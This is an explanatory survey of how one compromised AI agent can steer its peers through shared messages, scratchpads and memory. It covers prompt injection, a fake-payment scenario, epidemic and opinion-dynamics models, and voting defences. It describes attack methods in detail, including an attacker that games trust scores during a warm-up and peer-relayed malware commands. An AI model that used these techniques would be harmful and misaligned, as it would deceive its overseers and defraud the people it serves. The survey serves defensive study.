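# How one compromised AI agent can steer its peers through shared messages and memory

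## How agents work together and what it means for one to be compromised

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a text, called its context, and writes an output, which may be a reply or a call to a tool such as a web search. It then reads the result and repeats the process until it has finished the task. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and exchange text or files. Developers build such systems to divide labour among specialists and because, as Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Context Engineering 2.0*, several agents together can process more text than one agent could handle.

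Faults can also spread through this exchange. When one agent writes something false or hostile, its peers (the other agents in the system, whatever their rank) may read it, act on it and pass it on, even though no outside attacker ever reached them. This is called propagation, and each transfer of content from one agent to the next is a hop.

The running example is an imaginary company that uses four agents to deal with its suppliers. A planner acts as the orchestrator, which means it takes the user's request, assigns the work and decides what happens with the results. A researcher searches the web and reads incoming mail, and is the only agent that reads anything from outside the company. A writer drafts reports and payment requests. A payments agent is the only one with access to the company's bank, where it can move money. All four read and write the same notes file. Whether this arrangement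 is as sensible as it looks depends on what can pass between the agents.

### How an agent's context comes together

In *Trustworthy agents*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists four parts of an agent: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment that determines which files and systems the agent can access. The model receives information about the other three parts only as text.

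When the payments agent takes a turn, software collects the developer's standing instructions, a description of the bank tool, the planner's latest message, some lines from the notes file, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's own earlier outputs. It marks each piece with a role, such as "user" or "tool", joins the pieces and converts them into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model then predicts a continuation, one token at a time. If the continuation is formatted as a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result and repeats the process. In the formal model in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's own messages, tool calls and replies join its context for the next step, so a falsehood it has repeated once stays in that context.

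Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, condense the process into a formula. Leaving out the indices for time and agent, it is

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

where *a* is the action, *Q* the task, *m* whatever the agent has retrieved from memory, and *o* what it currently observes, which may include tool outputs, a shared workspace and other agents' contributions. The function π is the language model at work. No term in the formula stands for who wrote what. A developer who wants the agent to take account of authorship has to put the author's name into *o* or *m*, as more text.

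AI developers rank the sources of a model's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developers, and users. Tool outputs, such as the text of a web page, and assistant messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. In practice, however, the model receives this ranking as tokens in the same sequence as the text it is supposed to govern.

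Other technologies have had this problem and solved it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so anyone who could whistle the right tones could exploit them, until a standard of the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, in which an attacker could type a command into a form field and the database would execute it. The fix was to pass the input in a way that the database engine can never interpret as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that language models may never get such a fix, because they don't separate instructions from data and only predict the next token. The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which someone places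 text in an agent's context and the agent follows it as an instruction, although the sender had no authority to instruct it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models represented text as their own reasoning if it was written in that style, even when the role markers said otherwise. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which marker a passage had carried. They then applied the classifier to an ordinary conversation about gardening. It gave text in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were right, 83% when they removed the markers, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as coming from the user. Style also affected whether attacks worked. Attacks that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded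 61% of the time, compared with 10% for the same arguments reworded in a different style.

That finding is a particular concern for multi-agent systems. A language model writes a peer's message, often the same model that reads it, so the message may well sound like the receiving agent's own reasoning or like an orchestrator's instruction. The experiments used user messages and web pages, though, so it is only a plausible guess that the finding extends to messages from peers.

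*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) uses a cruder measure and finds that 61.5% to 82.3% of the vocabulary of system prompts also appears in users' messages, depending on the tokenizer. We would expect similar overlap between almost any two collections of English text, but the overlap does rule out telling instructions from data by their words alone.

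Training can still make a model separate instructions from data far more reliably. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) trained two small IBM models on text in which every instruction and every piece of data sits in its own labelled block, and the model should follow only an instruction that a special pointer names. On two published sets of injection attacks, success rates fell from 53–100% to 0.02–5.6%. The separation is still learned behaviour, and it sometimes fails. The 5.6% rate came from attacks through tool results, where agents are most exposed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats markers and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

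### Three channels between agents

Agents can reach each other's contexts by direct message, through a shared scratchpad, or through lasting shared memory.

A direct message goes from one agent to a named recipient. In some systems, as Hua and colleagues describe, software pastes one agent's output into the next agent's prompt, often after it has been summarized. Other systems use a fixed form with fields for the task, the input, the result and the reasoning. Programs can check these messages more easily, but the fields still hold free text. Each direct message has a sender, a recipient and a time of sending, which helps anyone who investigates later.

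A scratchpad is a working file where agents leave intermediate notes, like the notes file in the example. The researcher writes a line in the file instead of sending a message, and agents that open the file afterward have that line in context, even if the researcher had no reason to address them. If several agents edit the same paragraph, it may become unclear who wrote what.

Shared memory lasts longer, across rounds and tasks, and the system keeps changing it. Hu and colleagues divide its operation into three steps. In formation, the system extracts whatever seems worth keeping from an agent's work. In evolution, it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards what looks useless. In retrieval, it builds a query from the current situation and fetches entries that seem relevant. Each step can detach a statement from its source. When two entries are merged, the new entry has no single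 author, and a search by similarity of meaning can fetch it months later for an agent that did not exist when the originals were written. This creates a memory link, a dependency between two agents that never exchanged a message. Designers can label every entry with who added it and when, which Hua and colleagues say is typical, but a label helps only if it survives merging and something downstream uses it.

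Developers also separate agents' contexts. Hua and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, a programming tool in which each subagent has its own context window and instructions, and restricted tools. This keeps clutter out of the main conversation, but the subagent's report still goes back there, and that report is what a compromised subagent would falsify.

### What counts as compromised

A compromised agent is one whose outputs serve an aim that the system's operator did not give it. This definition applies whatever the cause, and the possible causes have little in common.

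Prompt injection is the best-known way to compromise an agent. The researcher agent opens a web page and follows an instruction hidden in it. A bad component can do the same damage. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks through tool descriptions, which can steer an agent before it calls any tool, and through backdoors, which are implanted behaviours that a later interaction triggers. An agent's operator can also be hostile. If the company hires its researcher agent from another firm, and that firm has given the agent its own instructions, the agent may obey that firm perfectly and still be compromised from the company's point of view.

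An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. It may have acquired a goal in training that nobody intended; OpenAI puts misaligned goals first in its list of specific risks. It may also misunderstand an instruction, as in OpenAI's example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files. Such a misunderstanding gives the agent an aim that its operator never gave it. A slip, such as transposing two digits in an account number, fits the definition poorly because it has no aim behind it. It still belongs on the list because the agent's peers find the same note in the file whatever the cause. The cause matters once somebody objects, because a determined agent can rephrase its message after a refusal or pick a more credulous reader. Experiments with random errors don't capture this behavior, so they probably understate what such an agent could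 do.

Security researchers often define compromise more narrowly. Ji and colleagues, for instance, assume that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents overstep their bounds only when adversarial input from outside prompts them to. These assumptions are reasonable for testing a defence against attackers, but they leave out goals learned in training and honest mistakes.

Influence between peers starts when the researcher is already compromised and the planner, writer and payments agent are still sound. The researcher can reach the others only through what it writes. A large separate literature covers how an outsider compromises the first agent. Some similar-looking failures don't count as peer influence. If all four agents open the same poisoned web page, the outsider has reached each of them directly. If all four run on the same model, they may share a flaw and fail together without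 exchanging any messages. And if the researcher steals a password and rewrites the payments agent's software, that is an ordinary break-in.

### Trust, and three questions about a message

Jing and colleagues locate the failure between agents in messages that the recipient treats "as trusted reasoning by default". To find out whether that happens, one needs a definition of trust that an experiment can measure. Inter-agent trust is how much more readily an agent accepts or acts on content because a peer sent it, compared with the same content from another source. For a message *x*,

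trust = P(agent acts on *x* | a peer sent it) − P(agent acts on *x* | another source sent it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the payments agent accepts a new account number in 60 of 100 trials when the number comes from the researcher, and in 55 of 100 when the identical sentence comes from an unknown web page. The agent is far too credulous, but its trust in peers accounts for only five percentage points. Measuring only how often it complies with peers would not separate this trust from general credulity. Given what Ye and colleagues found about style, the wording must also be the same from both sources. If the peer's message also sounds more like an agent, the experimenter has changed both the source and the style.

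Agents need some trust in each other to benefit from working together. A planner would gain little from having a researcher if it gave the researcher's notes no more weight than a random web page. But "trust" tends to cover three separate questions.

- Who sent this? Authentication answers it, with proof of which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way; digital signatures are the usual means.
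- May the sender cause this action? That is authorization, a rule about which actions a given sender can bring about.
- Is it true? No credential answers that one. Somebody has to compare the statement with the world, or with a record that the sender could not have touched.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, is quite precise about authority between agents. When one Claude model directs others, they should treat its instructions as those of an operator or user. Anthropic wants the orchestrator to treat the outputs they return as information, and any instructions in those outputs have no authority over it. The document has no comparable rule for reliability and leaves that to the model's judgement, with the example that a well-established programming tool deserves more credence than a dubious website.

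This is sensible but leaves a gap, because a false note need not contain an instruction. It might read only "The supplier's account number is such-and-such." An agent that treats the note strictly as data, with the full separation that Shbita and colleagues tried to train in, will still pay the wrong account.

### From a false note to a payment

Suppose the user asks the planner to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the researcher is compromised. The researcher's false note could reach the bank through the following steps, and a check could be placed at each one.

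1. The researcher looks up the supplier. Software could limit which sources it may open, and could start a record of provenance, meaning where each piece of content came from and which agents have changed it since.
2. The researcher writes in the notes file that the supplier has changed banks, and gives an account number. The file could refuse bank details from an agent whose job does not include them, or a program could compare the number with a supplier register that no agent can edit.
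3. The planner reads the file and asks the writer to prepare a payment request. At this point a label could show that the number rests on one agent's word, and the planner could ask for a second source.
4. The writer puts the number into a tidy document. Any "according to the researcher" may disappear in the rewriting, so the software would have to carry the provenance record over to the new text.
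5. The planner tells the payments agent to pay. The payments agent can verify that the message is really the planner's and that the planner may order payments. Both are true. A stricter system could block payments whose details derive from outside text, whoever passes them on.
6. The payments agent calls the bank tool. Ordinary code can compare the payee with the register before any money moves, and a person can approve or refuse.
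7. The system saves the new number to shared memory. Next month the payments agent retrieves it without any help from the researcher, whom the company may have replaced by then. An expiry date on the entry, or a way to delete everything that derives from a given agent, would be the last chance.

Between steps 2 and 5, the note changes from information sent to the planner into an instruction that the payments agent receives from a legitimate superior. The researcher has no access to the bank and doesn't need any. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a component uses its privileges on behalf of a party that has none. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and therefore recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, over trying to keep all malicious content out.

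However, the safeguard has to check the account number. The user did ask for a payment to this supplier, so a check on which tool the agent calls, or even on the amount, would find nothing wrong. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, and they count the arguments of a tool call as part of the action, so a payment to the wrong account qualifies. They also concede that the minimal set is often unknown in advance, and in this case it can be known only because a register exists.

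Human approval has a similar weak point. A manager who approves based on the writer's document is still relying on the researcher's number, which the writer has only reformatted. Approval adds protection to the extent that the manager consults something the agents did not write. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises that approval stay mandatory for payments and that application code check every tool call against what the user has authorized.

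A payment is also the easy case because it can be checked against a register. If the researcher had instead noted that the supplier was about to go bankrupt, and the planner had cancelled the contract, no simple lookup at step 6 would have caught the error.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models represent agents as points in a network and compute how far a false note would spread, given an assumed probability that each reader passes it on. They show how much the spread depends on the topology, the pattern of who can read whom. Because the probabilities are assumed, these models cannot show whether the payments agent would have accepted the number.

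Laboratory experiments give the best evidence about cause, because the experimenter plants a note, holds everything else fixed and counts what the peers do. Their results hold for the models and tasks tested, and models change within months. Attack tests on live networks are less controlled, but they involve real tools, real permissions and agents that different people have set up. A successful test proves that an attack route exists, but testers may fail only because they ran out of ideas or time.

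Incident reports show that something has happened in actual use. They do not show how often it happens, because nobody counts the false notes that peers ignored. Investigators also often have to work out from incomplete logs whether one agent influenced another or both responded to the same thing.

For some designs, researchers can prove that certain text can never affect certain actions. The proof holds as long as its assumptions do, but it covers only where data may flow, not whether the data is true, so a false entry in the supplier register would still get through. Protocol specifications are a different and weaker kind of evidence. They define what compliant software must do, such as sign its messages, but don't show whether any software complies.

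Finally, trials of defences measure how far a filter or training method lowers the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the aim defined by the study. The figure depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

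## Mathematical models of how one agent's influence spreads

Three kinds of mathematical models, all older than language models, describe how influence spreads through a group. Epidemic models count how many agents a false note reaches. Models of opinion dynamics compute how far one persistent agent moves the others. Theorems about voting and Byzantine agreement give conditions under which a group still decides well even when some members are wrong or hostile. Researchers have tried all three on language-model agents, with mixed results.

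### Epidemic models

Suppose that 5 peers read whatever an affected agent writes, and that the text sways each of them with probability 0.3. One affected agent then affects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. This average, counted while nearly everyone is still unaffected, is the reproduction number, *R*. Above 1, each hop reaches more agents than the last (1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4) until few unaffected agents remain. Below 1, the outbreak shrinks and ends. A filter that stops 40% of the messages lowers *R* to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The expected size of the whole outbreak, counting the agent that started it, is then

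1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

So even a quite poor filter can make the influence die out. Here it would only need to stop just over a third of the messages.

Individual outbreaks vary widely around the average of 10. With the filter in place, the first agent sways nobody in 37% of cases, and a few long chains account for most of the average. Without the filter, about 32% of outbreaks still die out by chance. So a tester who plants one false note and sees nothing happen has learned little about *R*.

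The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of unaffected agents. The company in the running example has four agents, so an outbreak of 10 is impossible. The main concern there is whether the note gets from the researcher to the payments agent. The threshold is more useful for large populations, such as thousands of assistants that exchange mail and documents.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the reproduction number *R* into five factors: how often agents make contact, how long an affected agent stays active, and the probabilities that a message arrives, that it influences the agent that reads it, and that its effect lasts. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves *R*. A filter can make messages less likely to arrive, and quick detection can shorten the active period. If a fleet contains several kinds of agent, each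 pair of kinds has its own product, and these products form a matrix. The threshold then applies to the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the overall growth factor per generation.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, turned the epidemic comparison into an experiment. Their agents chatted in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents picked an image from their album and asked a partner about it, and the partner stored the image in its own album. The attacker altered one image so that agents tended to pick it and, once they had it in context, produced a fixed harmful sentence. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the probability that a carrier who asks a question passes it on, and γ the probability that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

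d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term counts new carriers, which appear only when a carrier meets a non-carrier. It is divided by 2 because only half of the agents ask. The second term counts recoveries. If β ≤ 2γ, the image dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. This is the same threshold as before, because a carrier passes the image to β/2 agents per round for an average of 1/γ rounds, so *R* = β/(2γ). With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the values used for the paper's illustrative curves, *R* is 4 and 75% of the agents end up as carriers.

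Early growth is exponential, so a population's size gives it little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that if β = 1 and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

In simulations of up to a million agents, almost all of them had produced the harmful sentence before round 32. The attack started from a single album in groups of 256 and 1,024 agents, but the million-agent run started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. The paper's most famous number therefore doesn't come from one compromised agent. This does little harm to the conclusion, because by the paper's own formula a single starting point would have added about 14 rounds.

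*Agent Smith* is now mainly of historical interest. Its agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, and had no task except to chat about pictures. The text-based injections that Gu and colleagues tried for comparison infected no agents. Agents recovered only because a full album drops its oldest image. In one setting, shortening the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78% to 54%. Gu and colleagues proposed β ≤ 2γ as a target for defences but left open how to meet it.

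Later work has used text and newer models. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often an attack passed from one agent to another and found rates from 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.84 for MiniMax-M2.5. It then assumed that each agent has 5 peers, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per agent per cycle, and that each infected agent has a 0.05 probability of being cleaned up per cycle. Under these assumptions, about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant model. This figure is projected from measurements of pairs of agents to a hypothetical network of identical agents, and no one has observed an attack spreading through such a network.

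*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to observing spread. It simulated groups of people whose assistants never message each other and only read and write documents that the people exchange. In its larger simulations, 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna became infected, through chains of up to eight hops. An outside server restored a clean copy of the attack at each hop, so the assistants didn't have to remember it exactly. The success rate an attack needs to reach the threshold depends on how often assistants receive documents from each other, which the study also reports. In the quietest simulations, an assistant received 1.2 such documents on average, so an attack would have to succeed at least 83% of the time. In the busiest, the average was 4.6, and a success rate of 22% would be enough.

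Fitting the equations to observed curves has had limited success. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a spreading model to teams of five agents over five rounds and reports that it also matches the rough shape of curves from real attack logs, but curves that short are easy to fit. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tried two textbook epidemic models on alarm spreading through a simulated evacuation shelter. Recovered agents can relapse in one model and become immune in the other. Neither model reproduced both phases of the observed curve with a single pair of transmission and recovery rates. *Agent Smith* has a similar problem in its failed attacks, where the image kept spreading while the agents that carried it stopped producing the harmful sentence.

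The model also assumes that agents react independently, and violating this assumption undermines it more than changing rates do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists independence among the assumptions behind its threshold and notes that real fleets violate it, for instance through shared backends. In the extreme case, every agent runs on the same model and a note that sways one of them sways them all. *R* is still 1.5, because a note has a 30% chance of swaying all 5 readers. But the note now spreads through the entire network in 30% of cases and doesn't spread at all in the other 70%. If the filter also treats every copy of the note alike, it lowers the chance of spreading from 30% to 18%. In a network of 1,000 agents, the average outbreak is then about 180 agents, although *R* is 0.9 and the formula gives 10.

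Real fleets lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and mixing models may not make their agents much more independent. Gu and colleagues ran half of their agents on a different model, prepared the image to work against both models, and still infected almost every agent.

### Opinion dynamics

An epidemic model treats an agent as either affected or not. In a discussion, an agent can also become somewhat more inclined to believe that the supplier has changed banks. Models of opinion dynamics represent the strength of that belief as a number between 0 and 1.

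In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its peers' opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups, adds an attachment to the starting opinion. In the form that *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) uses, agent *i* updates as follows:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(0)

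Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's susceptibility, from 0 (it never moves) to 1 (it only follows its peers), and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention it gives to agent *j*.

In a simple example, one attacker's opinion stays fixed at 1 and two honest agents start at 0. Each honest agent has a susceptibility of 0.8 and gives equal weight to the attacker and to the other honest agent. After one round, both are at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, entirely because of the attacker. From the second round on, each also reads the other's shifted opinion, and both move to 0.56, then 0.62, then 0.65. They settle where *x* = 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5*x*), which gives *x* = 0.67. The attacker contributes 0.40 of this directly, and the other honest agent contributes 0.27, all of which originally came from the attacker.

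If the attacker's weight is *w*, the general result for this case is

*x* = *sw* / (1 − *s*(1 − *w*))

Lowering susceptibility from 0.8 to 0.4 brings the honest agents down to 0.25. Leaving it at 0.8 and cutting the attacker's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 gives almost the same result, 0.29. However, less susceptible agents also respond less to good corrections, and cutting the attacker's weight requires some idea of who the attacker is.

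When *s* = 1, the formula gives *x* = 1 for any positive weight. Agents with no attachment to their starting opinion are therefore eventually fully persuaded by the attacker, even if they give it little weight. With a weight of 0.1, their opinion has only reached 0.65 after ten rounds, so limiting the number of rounds provides some defence.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a paper led by researchers at the German security centre CISPA, applied this model to language-model agents. They separate two kinds of resistance. One, γ, is attachment to the original belief, and the other, α, is reluctance to leave the current one. Both combine into a single quantity that takes the place of *s* in the formula above:

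ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

If γ = 0, then ψ = 1 whatever α is. An agent that only changes its mind slowly still eventually gives in, so it needs something that keeps pulling it back to its starting position. Abedini and colleagues suggest using strict system prompts or grounding the agent in verified external databases. In the running example, the supplier register would provide that pull.

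They also derive how the attacker's share of the group's average final opinion depends on its position. For six agents with ψ = 0.8 who divide their attention equally, the formulas give a share of 83% if the attacker is the hub of a star, 54% if everyone reads everyone, and 40% if the attacker is one of the star's outer agents. The three positions ranked in the same order in their experiments. As the group grows, the share of an attacker outside the hub falls towards zero if the others continue to divide their attention equally, but a hub attacker's share never falls below ψ, so adding agents does little to protect against a compromised orchestrator.

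To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. They used six language models and 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools. After every round, each agent stated a probability for each answer. When fitted to all the rounds, the equations explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in these probabilities. When fitted only to rounds up to round 7 and used to predict rounds 8 to 10, they explained 77% to 97%.

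The fit is good for such a simple model, but the prediction test is easier than it sounds. The discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change would probably have done well too. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also warns that when a fit estimates the attention weights along with the agents' traits, the resulting numbers mix the agents' habits with the effects of the particular network, so they may not carry over to another team.

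A separate study, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), largely supports this picture. It found average susceptibilities above 80%, so the 0.8 in the worked example is realistic. The classical models closely fit the behavior of agents running DeepSeek V3 but poorly fit that of agents running Mistral Large. A Mistral model also had the worst fit in Abedini and colleagues' tests.

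Their proposed defence acts on the attacker's weight. The system's owner asks the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers, squares each agent's accuracy to get a trust score (80% correct gives 0.64), and prints the score beside everything that agent says. The readers have instructions to follow the high-trust consensus. In a second version, the owner also checks a random 20% of the real questions and updates the scores. The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents' initially correct answers that end up wrong, on questions the group gets right without an attacker:

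| Model | No defence | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker behaves well during it | Warm-up plus random checks, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up works well against a naive attacker. But if the attacker answers honestly until the scores are fixed, the warm-up is much worse than no defence, because the owner is now vouching for the attacker. This is expected from the formula, since raising the attacker's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 in the three-agent example moves the honest agents from 0.67 to 0.78.

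Abedini and colleagues regard the version with random checks as a practical compromise. That seems generous, since for three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no defence. The checks also require the owner to know the right answers to some of the real questions. An attacker that lied only about one account number would keep an excellent score, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility for attackers who target only specific decisions.

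The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models assume that agents only average opinions, an assumption that language-model agents break. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that in both models, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. Two agents that each begin 60% sure can never reach 90%, even if each has separate evidence to contribute. If no agent starts below 0.2, an agent at 0.2 also cannot drop to 0 after finding a flaw in the attacker's argument. The equations include only positions and weights, not arguments. They describe stubbornness well, but they probably understate the difference between a well-made lie and a badly made one.

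### Voting and Byzantine agreement

If persuasion is hard to prevent, a designer can have several agents decide independently and accept only decisions that enough of them support. Computer scientists have studied this problem since long before language models, in networks where some machines are Byzantine, meaning they may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers.

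In a classic 1982 result, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that if up to *f* members of a group may be traitors and messages are unsigned, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to guarantee that the honest ones reach the same decision, and that they follow the sender's order if the sender is honest.

An example with three agents shows why a smaller group fails. Suppose the planner tells the payments agent "hold", but the writer reports that the planner told it "pay". If the writer is lying, the payments agent must follow the honest planner and hold. But the planner could instead be the traitor, having given the two agents different orders. The payments agent sees the same messages in both cases, so it holds in both. The writer, told "pay" by the planner and "hold" by the payments agent, pays by the same reasoning. So when the planner is the traitor, the two honest agents make different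 decisions. Adding a fourth agent gives each of them an extra report that breaks the tie.

Signatures remove the ambiguity because the writer cannot forge a signed "pay" from the planner, and a planner that signs two conflicting orders exposes itself when the recipients compare them. If nobody can forge a signature and messages arrive on time, honest members can agree however many traitors there are. They may still agree on an order containing the researcher's false account number, because signatures don't verify that an order's contents are correct.

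Without signatures, the company's four agents are the minimum needed to tolerate one traitor. However, the theorem assumes that honest members stay honest. A conventional server runs the same program whatever messages it receives, but the messages a language-model agent reads affect what it does next. If the researcher's text persuades the planner to vote with the researcher, *f* is 2, and the group would need seven members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this, and from the randomness of model outputs, that the classical guarantees don't apply to such networks. This goes slightly too far, because the theorem still holds for the final number of traitors. But nobody can fix that number in advance, and an attacker who can register fake identities may raise it without persuading anyone.

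Ordinary mistakes also count toward the number of faults a group can tolerate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers as Byzantine, since their peers cannot tell them from hostile ones. A group of seven agents can tolerate two faults. If each agent independently errs on 10% of tasks, more than two are wrong on 2.6% of tasks with no attacker present. If one of the seven is an attacker, the group can tolerate only one error among the other six, and more than one of them errs on 11% of tasks.

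In tests, real agents have done both better and worse than the bound. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) put between one and six malicious agents into networks of seven. On school-level mathematics problems, the networks kept their consensus with up to six malicious members in most topologies, far more than the two that the theorem allows. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that agents have only each other's messages to go on, because an agent can solve a mathematics problem for itself. It could not work out a supplier's account number that way. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked agents to settle on a number that an honest member had proposed, with a controlled share of malicious agents among them. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they reached no decision. For a payment, that is safer than agreeing on a wrong number, but it makes the job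 easier for an attacker who only wants to obstruct.

Simple majority voting relies on a different theorem, Condorcet's. Under that theorem, if each voter is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions, and the important one here is that voters act independently.

If five reviewers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in 0.9% of cases. If all five also read the same notes file, and a note in it misleads all of them in 5% of cases, the majority will be wrong in those cases and in 0.9% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.8% overall. Each reviewer's error rate rises only from 10% to 14.5%. Five independent reviewers with that higher rate would produce a wrong majority in 2.4% of cases, so most of the increase from 0.9% to 5.8% comes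 from the reviewers being wrong on the same cases.

More reviewers of the same kind won't repair this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *N* voters, each correct with probability *p*, whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

Var = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*

When ρ = 0, this variance shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Otherwise it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. Comparing the two cases gives an effective number of independent voters, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). In the example, ρ is 0.31, so the five reviewers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to only about 3.2.

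Language models make correlated errors even when no note has been compromised. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models grading text was equivalent to about two independent votes. Part of such a correlation arises because some items are hard for every model. To isolate the rest, the study also simulated judges that vote independently on items of the same difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

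A designer can also change how many votes a decision needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and used it to choose thresholds when wrongly accepting does more harm than wrongly rejecting, or the reverse. Changing the threshold helps against ordinary errors but not against the note in the example. If all five reviewers had to approve a payment, independent errors would let a bad one through in only 0.001% of cases, but the shared note would still get one through in 5%.

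Keeping enough reviewers from reading the note helps more. If two of the five check the supplier register and never open the notes file, the note still misleads the other three, and the majority is wrong as often as before. If three do this, the majority's error rate falls from 5.8% to about 2.2%.

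## Laboratory experiments on messages between agents

The spreading and opinion models depend on assumed numbers, such as the probability that a false note sways the agent that reads it, which researchers can measure in the laboratory. The experiments below date from 2024 and 2025. Their criteria for a successful attack range from an agent running a malicious program to an agent giving a nonsensical quiz answer, so a higher success rate doesn't mean a more dangerous attack.

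### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, ran the most direct test of inter-agent trust. They gave agents a tool for running commands on a computer, then tried to make them install a program that would give an attacker control of it. In one condition, the user sent the malicious request. In another, the researchers hid it in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. To test trust between agents, they had one agent read the poisoned document and call a second agent, which had the command tool. Every agent had standing instructions to work "efficiently and securely".

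The results changed a great deal between versions of the paper:

| Source of the command | Earlier version: models that complied (of 17) | Latest version: models that complied (of 18) | Latest version: prompts that worked (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% | 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 58% |
| Peer | 82.4% | 100% | 81% |

In the earlier version, twice as many models complied with a peer as with a user. In the latest version, the difference is one model, Llama 4, which ran the command for a peer but never for the user.

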